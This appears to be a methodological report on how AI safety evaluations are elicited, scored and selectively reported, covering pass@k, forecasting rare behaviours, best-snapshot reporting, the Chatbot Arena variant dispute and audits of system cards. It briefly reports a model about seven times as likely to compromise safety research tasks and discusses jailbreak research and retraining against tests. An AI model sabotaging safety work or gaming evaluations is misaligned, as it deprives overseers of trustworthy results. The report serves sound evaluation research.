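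How the developer divides its tries among prompts also matters. Suppose one of 15 prompts works 20% of the time and the other 14 never work. Ten tries of each prompt will reveal the ability 89% of the time, but 150 tries of a single prompt picked at random will reveal it only about 7% of the time. Repeating a method helps if it works occasionally, but the developer needs to try a variety of methods to find an ability that only one particular tool or prompt brings out.

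Even a high score can underestimate a model's ability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the upper bound. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

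### Telling a real maximum from a lucky one

Scores can differ between attempts because one prompt works better than another or because one snapshot has learned something that another lacks. The maximum should keep these differences because a user could exploit them. Scores also differ by chance, depending on which items the test contains and how the model happens to answer them, and a user can't exploit a score that is high for this reason.

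A single success can be conclusive if someone can check it. If a model has produced an exploit that works on the intended target, the developer knows the model can do this, however many attempts failed. Luck is a much bigger problem when the developer compares the highest percentage score with a threshold.

Suppose a model's true score is 56%, and the developer will treat it as dangerous if it scores 60% or higher. On a test of 200 items, the model has a 14% chance of getting at least 120 (60%) right. If the developer tests 12 snapshots, all truly at 56%, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 84%. If shared items give the errors a correlation of 0.5, that chance falls to about 54%.

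The developer can check whether the top score is real by rerunning the same snapshot, prompt and tools on fresh items. With 800 new items, a snapshot whose true score is 56% has only a 1.2% chance of reaching 60% again, while one whose true score is 64% has a 99% chance. At the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the true score is above 60% if the new score is 63% or more, and below 60% if it is 57% or less. A score in between is inconclusive, and a cautious developer should then act as if the model had reached the threshold.

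Rerunning only the top scorer can miss the most capable snapshot, so rerunning the top three is much safer. If one of the 12 snapshots has a true score of 62% and the rest have 56%, the stronger one ranks first on the original 200 items only a little over half the time, but in the top three about 80% of the time.

The original scores are sometimes enough, without a rerun. A snapshot whose true score is 60% has less than a 5% chance of getting 108 (54%) or fewer of 200 items right. If the highest of the 12 scores is 54% or lower, the developer can conclude that every tested snapshot is below 60%. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the conclusion requires all 12 scores to be that low. However, if every snapshot's true score were 50% and their errors were independent, all 12 would score 54% or lower only 23% of the time. The conclusion also covers only the prompts and tools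 that the developer used.

New items are also necessary because a model may have seen the old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model's memory had inflated this result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Rerunning the same 41 tasks would have reproduced the inflation, so OpenAI built a second set from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this set, GPT-6 Astra still gained control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are good evidence of a real advance, even if the original 100% was too high.

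A rerun can use a different target as well as different items. In another OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test build lacked some of the public version's security protections. They asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The first run alone could not have shown whether the model could break into the public version.

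The same care applies when a developer corrects a faulty top score. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its method for catching cheating on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found 11 more tainted answers from Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent set-up. It reran those questions with the leaked material blocked, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell by 0.24 percentage points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. For single agents, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring set-up and marked three answers wrong without rerunning the questions. This corrected the headline score, but the other set-ups did not get the same stricter check.

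### Estimating success over many tries

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the model k times and see whether anything works, but this gives a yes or no that depends heavily on luck. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a better estimator. With n runs, of which c succeed, and k no larger than n,

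pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 runs. Its pass@1 is 2%. For thirty tries, most of the terms cancel and leave

1 − (70 × 69)/(100 × 99) = 51%.

The estimator is unbiased because any group of k runs, chosen without looking at the results, contains a success with the probability being estimated, so the expected share of groups with a success equals that probability. Putting the observed 2% into 1 − (1−p)^30 instead gives 45%. That shortcut is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

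An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. Two successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate from 0.24% to 7.0%, at 95% confidence. The chance of at least one success in thirty tries could therefore be as low as 7% or as high as 89%. A developer that publishes only the 51% estimate hides this uncertainty.

With several tasks, the developer should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%. Calculating pass@10 from that average would give 99.9%, but the correct figure is 50%, because more tries don't help with the second task.

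The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. According to OpenAI, the model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once, with an average of 27%. The number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the average success rate is more relevant to one who gets a single chance before the defenders notice.

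ExploitBench pools attempts more generously. The model gets five attempts at each vulnerability, and a single attempt that achieves full control earns all 16 points. If none does, the model gets a point for each distinct step it shows in any attempt. A model that shows three steps in one attempt and four different steps in another therefore scores 7 out of 16, although no single attempt achieved more than four. This is reasonable if an attacker could combine the steps, but the score does not measure a typical best attempt.

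### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

The pass@k formula can't estimate success over a million tries from a thousand runs. A model in public use may receive billions of requests, so a developer also needs to know about behaviour that its tests are too small to show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from small tests to larger numbers of requests using extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values.

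Each query has an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny p, but a few have a much larger one, and those few determine the risk. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, a developer can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word, even when the behaviour is far too rare to appear in repeated sampling.

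The method converts each p to ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and fits a line to the highest values. The fit assumes that the share of queries above a high value ψ falls exponentially, as e^(b−aψ), with a and b estimated from the data. Among n queries, the largest ψ is typically where this share equals 1/n. Solving for the largest probability gives

−ln p_max = e^(−b/a) × n^(−1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln p_max by the same number. For example, if the largest elicitation probability in the developer's tests is typically one in a billion among 100 queries and one in a million among 1,000, then −log₁₀ p_max falls from 9 to 6, a division by 1.5. The remaining rows of the table apply the same division for each further tenfold increase in n.

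| Queries | Exponent | Typical largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9 | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no unwanted behaviour. But a million similar queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in sixty tries.

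Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts predicted behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions over up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. But forecasts this long are sensitive to the fit. If the true divisor in the example were 1.4 instead of 1.5, the last figure would be 0.65%, and if it were 1.6, it would be 3.4%. Later, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed a similar problem in predicting pass@k, where standard ways of fitting the curve predict poorly from small samples. They got better predictions by modelling how success rates vary between problems and by using more of their samples on the hardest ones.

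The forecast also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who studies the model's answers and improves each prompt may find one with a high elicitation probability in far fewer queries than ordinary users would. A developer can use the method to forecast accidents and casual misuse, but a low forecast is weak evidence that skilled attackers will fail.

### Comparing models that had different numbers of attempts

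The highest score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. If two identical models each solve a task 2% of the time, and one gets 10 tries and the other 150, the first will probably appear unable to do the task and the second able. Similarly, suppose a developer reports the best of 12 snapshots for its new model and a single snapshot for its old one. If every snapshot's true accuracy is 56% on 200 items, with independent errors, the new model's reported score will average 61.7%, nearly six points above the old model's, only because more of its snapshots were tested.

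With the pass@k estimator, a developer can correct for unequal numbers of tries without new runs. If it has 100 runs of one model and 10 of another, it can calculate pass@10 for both. If the first model succeeded in 2 of its 100 runs, its pass@10 is 19%. The developer can't correct for unequal effort on prompts and tools this way, because no formula shows how the less thoroughly tested model would have done with better ones.

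Giving two models the same number of tries may still be an unequal comparison if one uses more output per try. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how compiled programs function, OpenAI reports that with four tries GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. GPT-6 Astra used about a quarter as much output, so it could have had about 16 tries for the same amount. The comparison at four tries therefore understates GPT-6 Astra's advantage for an attacker with a fixed output budget. On another test, ExploitGym, OpenAI plots success against the amount of output, so readers can compare models at whatever budget they think realistic.

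Differences in snapshots cause the same difficulty. METR found that Claude Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The released version of Mythos Preview may have been better than that checkpoint, in which case the gain between releases would be smaller than the gain METR measured.

### Which snapshot developers report

In February 2026, Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on biological and chemical tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. It used every snapshot's scores to assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and many of the results it published in that area come from whichever snapshot scored highest. In the rest of the system card, the results are generally for the released model.

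The reason to use the highest score is that a lower score on the final snapshot may not mean the model has become less capable. Later training can make a model less willing to show an ability without removing it, and someone with access to the weights might restore the ability with more training. Luck also pushes the highest score upwards, so this rule errs towards false alarms. However, the combined results may not describe any model that existed, because the biology score may come from one snapshot and the hacking score from another. They are also a poor measure of progress, because the next model may have more or fewer snapshots.

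The rule protects people only if a high score has consequences. Anthropic had set thresholds on its AI research tests below which it could easily rule out the need for its next level of safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees to conclude that the model did not need those safeguards. That conclusion may well have been right, since the tests covered a narrow set of tasks, but the highest score did not determine it. Anthropic also prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not depend entirely on this judgement.

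Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to show what the public will get. The main exceptions are tests of the helpful-only version and some tests by outsiders, who may receive versions with or without safety training.

One exception was a test of running online influence campaigns, where the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with Anthropic's second, more serious tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt that the model is over the threshold, but they are not evidence that it is under it. When a test can't settle which side of the threshold a model is on, developers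 should build a better test and keep the stricter safeguards in place until then.

The final-snapshot rule seems to have continued with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic stated the rule for version 5.1 in the opening section of the system card, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, found no meaningful differences between that section in the 5.2 card and earlier ones (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 5.2 card also includes a summary by METR, an outside tester, of a different snapshot. METR (2026) gives its observations of Mythos 5.2 as of September 23 and notes that the snapshot is called "Model 3 Early" in its later, broader study of Anthropic. METR judged this snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but the released model might not score the same.

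Outside testing and studies with human participants take time, so some developers run them on a nearly finished model and apply the results to the released one. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini includes red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) and two persuasion studies that were run on a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI judged that the conclusions still held for the released model, which had only small further improvements from training. All the other results came from the final model.

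This is a sensible compromise if the developer checks that the two checkpoints behave alike, but a small check won't be enough to establish this. If both score 56% on separate sets of 200 items, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points. A better check would use several thousand automated items that cover the abilities the human studies measured.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores for its older models may come from later versions of those models and so may differ from the scores published at launch, which complicates comparisons between models. In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI separates the tests that inform its judgement on each serious level of risk from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which high scores bear on the decision.

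The final snapshot is the right choice for telling customers how a model behaves and for comparing releases, but testing it alone is not enough to rule out a dangerous ability. For that, the developer should set the threshold before testing, use the highest score from any snapshot or elicitation method, rerun the top few on fresh items, and report the number of attempts. Discussing the biological tests of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz complains that it is unclear what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's next threshold. Those tests included research plans that teams wrote with the model's help, none of which had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even with a clear threshold, a low maximum gives limited reassurance, because if 16 independent plans all scored 3 or less, up to 17% of similar plans could still score higher, at 95% confidence.

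## How favourable safety results come to be reported selectively

A developer arguing that a model is ready for release benefits from reporting its lowest danger score, although a developer looking for danger should report the highest. By the time it argues for release, it usually has many results to choose from. Readers who see only the most favourable ones can get a false picture, even if every result is accurate.

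### Where selection enters

The developer makes at least seven choices on the way to a published result, and any of them can tilt it.

| Choice | An option that makes the model look safer |
|---|---|
| Variant | Report the snapshot with the fewest failures, even if users will get a different one |
| Test | Leave out a test that went badly, or never run it |
| Prompt and format | Use a question format in which the new model scores no higher than the old one |
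| Metric | Report the average success rate on dangerous tasks, not the share solved at least once |
| Judge | Use the grader that counts borderline answers as harmless |
| Comparison model | Compare with whichever earlier model behaved worst |
| Moment of stopping | Stop testing or retraining as soon as the result is good |

If each of the seven choices had only two reasonable options, the developer could produce 2⁷ = 128 versions of the same result. Most would be similar, because they come from the same model and overlapping prompts, but the developer needs only one favourable version to report.

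Sometimes a team deliberately leaves out a bad result that it knows would change readers' minds. Selective reporting can also happen without anyone hiding anything. Suppose a team trains a snapshot, finds that it fails a test, changes the training and tests again. On the seventh round a snapshot passes, and the team reports only that result because that is the snapshot it will release. The team may not think of the six earlier failures as results.

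The purpose of safety testing is to find and fix faults, so the retraining itself is not a problem as long as readers know that it happened. For the biological screening test described at the start of the report, they know because SecureBio published the results from before and after the fix.

### Retraining until the test passes

Even if the retraining had no effect, a variant at the 2% limit would have a 25% chance of passing the earlier 500-prompt test at least once in ten rounds, each with new prompts.

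In practice, retraining usually targets the failures, which changes what the test measures. Suppose a snapshot has a hazard rate of 3% and fails 15 of the 500 prompts. The team trains it further on those 15 prompts and others like them. This fixes four-fifths of the failures on the test, but only a fifth of the failures on the wider range of prompts that users write. The next snapshot fails 3 test prompts, or 0.6%, while its true hazard rate is 2.4%. The p-value for the null hypothesis that the rate is 2% or more is 1.0%, so the snapshot passes even though its true rate is over the limit. It would still pass after a Bonferroni correction for two snapshots, which lowers the significance threshold to 2.5%.

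The p-value is wrong because it is calculated as if the test prompts were a random sample of what users write, but after the retraining they are a sample of what the developer has already worked on. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, discuss such problems under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They draw on a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which the "regressional" category covers the winner's curse and the "causal" category covers an intervention that changes the score without changing what it is meant to measure, as in the example above. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a gap between score and behaviour isn't enough to identify which mechanism caused it.

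*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's score on one kind of test can rise without a general improvement. The researchers fine-tuned one base model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They then tested each version on 500 held-out questions from the same site, with a language model as judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data had brought no general improvement. Exposing the problem took a different kind of test, because the Arena questions were already held out and new ones of the same kind would not have revealed it.

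Outsiders don't know how often developers retrain against a particular safety test, or how many rounds typically come before a reported pass.

### The Chatbot Arena case

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on which answers people prefer, so it is not evidence about safety results.

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets its chance of beating model j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

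Singh and colleagues gathered records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected random contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. These attributions are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker, and the ranking of companies partly reflects the timing of Meta's launch.

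The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't name the company, but adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place. That model was not the one most people could download. The site's operator wrote that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

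Singh and colleagues next simulated how much a provider gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. They gave a family of variants an average score of 1,200, generated contests, fitted the Bradley–Terry model and recorded the highest score. In the main text, the gain from 20 variants is about 50 points, but in a summary in the same paper, it is about 100 points from only 10. These figures are hard to reconcile, because by the normal-curve calculation used earlier, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the first gain and 65 to produce the second.

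LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, criticised this weakness in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the plot behind the 100-point claim drew scores from a normal curve whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, a provider that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes gained about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The gain is larger with fewer votes. At 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

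*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator, makes the more important objection that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. If one fine-tune really is better than another, a benchmark that identifies it is working as intended. The objection is correct about luck, but it leaves two problems. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, points out that voters may like things that have little to do with quality, such as bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. And a company that tries 27 variants can overtake a company that has a slightly better family of models but submits only one variant.

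Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each give or take about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' error bars overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two copies with margins that wide will differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues' point was that noise alone can move a model several places, which helps a provider that may discard the lower score. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is more than noise usually produces, so some of it is probably a real difference. The experiment had only two pairs, so it shows that the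 strategy can work but doesn't measure how much Meta gained from it.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show their model too rarely. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It had also said that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison found that answer disappointing, because a provider can still choose which variant to release based on the scores.

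Some rules have since changed. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The operator had first planned to do this only when more than ten models were tested in parallel. New votes reduce the overstatement that comes from luck. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones reduces an 11-point overstatement to about 7. A provider that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

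The policy still lets providers test several variants privately, and Arena still gives those results only to the provider. It does not include the ban on withdrawing scores or the cap on variants tested at a time (three, for example) that Singh and colleagues had asked for. It also does not require a footnote giving the number of variants behind each top score, which Willison had asked for.

### What audits of safety reports have found

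No comparable study has counted the unreported variants behind a safety result. Outsiders have mostly checked what developers' reports leave out, but a gap in a report is weaker evidence of selective reporting than the discovery of a bad result that was withheld.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether developers' reports included tests of a model both without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). A low score with safeguards may only reflect refusals, and a score without them doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

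OpenAI's report on o1 included results both with and without safeguards. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune the model, which makes safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without specifying how often they refused. In its only public sentence about its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1, Meta said it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

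These gaps don't all favour the developer. Google's choice could make a model look less capable of harm, while Anthropic's would tend to make it look more capable. Bowen and colleagues found missing information and inconsistent terms, but did not find that any company had dropped a bad result after seeing it. The models are also old, and Anthropic's more recent cards, as described earlier, cover both kinds of version.

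Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and lacked detail. The public could use the model, labelled experimental, from March 2025. A short model card followed in April, and the more detailed version that later reviewers assessed is dated June 27. Users therefore had no safety results for the first weeks, though a delay holds back good results as well as bad ones. Showing bias would require evidence that developers take longer to publish unfavourable reports, which one late card can't provide.

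In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess the Gemini report and two others from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They chose these reports because all three were among the most detailed available. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria for some test, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or a description of what results would have changed its conclusion. For each report's best-reported test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, the o3 report 11 of 20, and the Opus 4 report 11 of 23.

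Two of their examples show how a gap in reporting can make a model look less worrying. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. This format hid an improvement in a dangerous skill. When SecureBio later used a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

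Neither example shows that a company picked the favourable option on purpose. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI had stated which format it used. Reed and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the value of fuller reporting, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often missing details would have made a model look worse.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's 2026 card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The 2026 card includes a finding by the UK's AI institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm had also worsened. Simula argues that Anthropic placed these declines under a reassuring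 headline, and calls this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

At the launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This description and the sevenfold rise can both be true. If a score averages 20 kinds of misbehaviour that each occur 1% of the time, and one of them rises to 7%, the average rises only to 1.3%. Using an average as the headline is a selection of metric, and it matters to readers who read no further. But Anthropic also published the unfavourable result, so it gave that result less emphasis rather than suppressing it. Simula's summary gives the ratio without the two underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour is.

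Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because those results depend on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions that leaked into training data, though it still disclosed more about this than its competitors. Simula found similar limits in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and similar declines in safety in the documentation for GPT-5.5.

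Reviewers who see private material can test for suppression more directly. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it generally represented its evidence clearly. A later review by METR (2026) was much more critical of a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the model had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. METR considered the argument weak but did not accuse Anthropic of hiding results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

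METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is some of the best evidence against widespread suppression. But it concerns only what the companies showed METR, and a reviewer who sees one model's results may never learn about thirty discarded snapshots.

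### Why developers withhold results

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A biological test may contain information that would help someone build a weapon, and published questions can enter training data and make the test invalid. Reed and colleagues think such concerns may explain some of the gaps they found, and suggest publishing a single example with the name of the pathogen removed. Neither concern applies to counts, such as the number of variants tested and the number that failed.

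Time is also a constraint, since developers often run their final tests shortly before a launch. A team that has replaced a snapshot may also see no point in writing about it. Customers have little use for the hazard rate of a model they will never use, but they can't judge the released snapshot's score without knowing how many others the developer considered. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for reporting tests, therefore includes among its transparency items whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it.

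Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a fact can be both commercially valuable and relevant to risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had then endorsed editorial independence. The companies said they worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another.

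Developers who control publication can bias the record even if every published review is honest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes contracts with an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but still requires it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. If developers block mainly the critical reviews, the published ones will be too favourable on average. The disclosed dates at least let readers count the blocked reviews.

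A developer can also select results by choosing who tests its models, because a test that isn't run can't produce an unfavourable result. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. An unfavourable finding from that institute had appeared in the card for Mythos 5. The order of these events doesn't show that the finding led Anthropic to decline.

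### The opposite bias in research papers

In academic research, publication bias occurs when a study's chance of publication depends on its result. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes this bias in machine learning as a "chronic allergy to negative results". Authors are reluctant to write up failures and journals prefer successes, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the bias. *Reproducibility* (2025) also finds that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and says that this leaves policymakers with a poor understanding of the technology's limits.

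In research on attacks, the positive result is a model that misbehaves. A paper reporting that a new jailbreak defeats five well-known models is easier to publish than one reporting that it failed on all five. This is an inference from the general tendency for positive results to be published more easily, and the size of the effect for attack papers is unknown, but it should make models look easier to break in the published record than they are.

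Selection within a paper adds to this. Suppose researchers try 20 attacks on 50 requests each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. On average, the best-scoring attack will succeed on 18.5% of its requests. Ulurmak and Kurban accordingly did not count a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

Averaging a system card with a jailbreak paper doesn't cancel the developers' bias towards favourable results against the researchers' bias towards successful attacks, because the two documents usually measure different things. A card might give the failure rate on a fixed set of requests, and a paper the success rate of the strongest attack found. A verified jailbreak also remains a real weakness however many failed attempts went unpublished. The unpublished attempts matter more for questions about how common such weaknesses are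 and which defences work.

### What a reader can infer from outside

Medical researchers reviewing many studies of one treatment can look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true effect, so the points form a funnel. If researchers left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one side of the funnel has a gap.

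The method needs many independent studies of the same effect, in a range of sizes, and statisticians usually advise against it with fewer than ten. A system card reports one model's results on a variety of hazards, so its tests don't measure a common effect. The tests also aren't independent, because they share a model and often a judge, and they may all be about the same size. Pooling many cards could help if developers kept using the same tests, but developers change the tests as models improve.

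A reader of a single card can still check whether its results cluster suspiciously close to the cut-off. Suppose a card reports that a model passed tests for six hazards, each with 500 prompts and at most 4 failures allowed. Counts of 0 or 1 throughout would fit a model whose failure rates are well below the limit. Counts of 3 or 4 on all six would be suspicious, because chance variation should have put some above the cut-off and others at 1 or 2. If the tests are independent, the chance of six such counts is below 0.5%, whatever the true failure rates are. The reader still couldn't tell whether the developer had dropped failed tests, retrained the model until it passed each one, or stopped each test when the result was favourable.

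Comparing a card with earlier ones can reveal that a test has disappeared or a metric has changed, which is how Simula noticed the reduced disclosure about leaked questions. New tests of the released model are more informative. If outsiders repeated 20 favourable tests with new prompts, and the tests were independent and the original results had not been selected, 18 or more results would be worse by chance only about 0.02% of the time.

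If a developer does not disclose how many variants it tested, the reader can calculate how many would undermine the result. With a 1% limit on the hazard rate and Bonferroni's correction, a variant with no failures in 500 prompts passes at the 5% level if the developer chose it from up to 7 variants, but not from 8. With no failures in 1,000 prompts, it passes even as the best of 1,100. A large enough test can therefore make luck an unlikely explanation even when the number of variants is unknown, but only if the developer did not train on the prompts.

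## Recording and disclosing the whole search

If a developer records and discloses its whole search, a reader can correct for the number of variants tested instead of guessing it. The record has to begin before the first test, because afterwards nobody can be sure what the developer would have counted as a failure.

### Before testing: a written plan

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its next model, Larch (an invented name), helps with fewer than 2% of requests to write malware. It will train 24 snapshots and release one. Writing down the claims, families, thresholds, error standard and stopping rule before any results exist is called preregistration. Larch's plan could be as short as this:

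1. The claim is that the released snapshot's hazard rate is below 2% on English-language requests.
2. The family is every variant the developer might release. A snapshot with a different system prompt (its standing instructions) counts as another variant.
3. Every snapshot gets the same 500 prompts. The one with the fewest failures becomes the candidate, and the later snapshot wins a tie.
4. The candidate gets 2,000 new prompts and passes with 29 or fewer failures. The chance of releasing a snapshot whose hazard rate is 2% or more must stay below 5%.
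5. Testing stops after 24 snapshots and one confirmation run. If the candidate fails, the developer postpones the release and files a new plan that counts the failed attempt.

A snapshot with a hazard rate of exactly 2% would pass the fourth step 4.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass 98% of the time. No correction for the 24 snapshots is needed, because only one of them is put through the deciding test.

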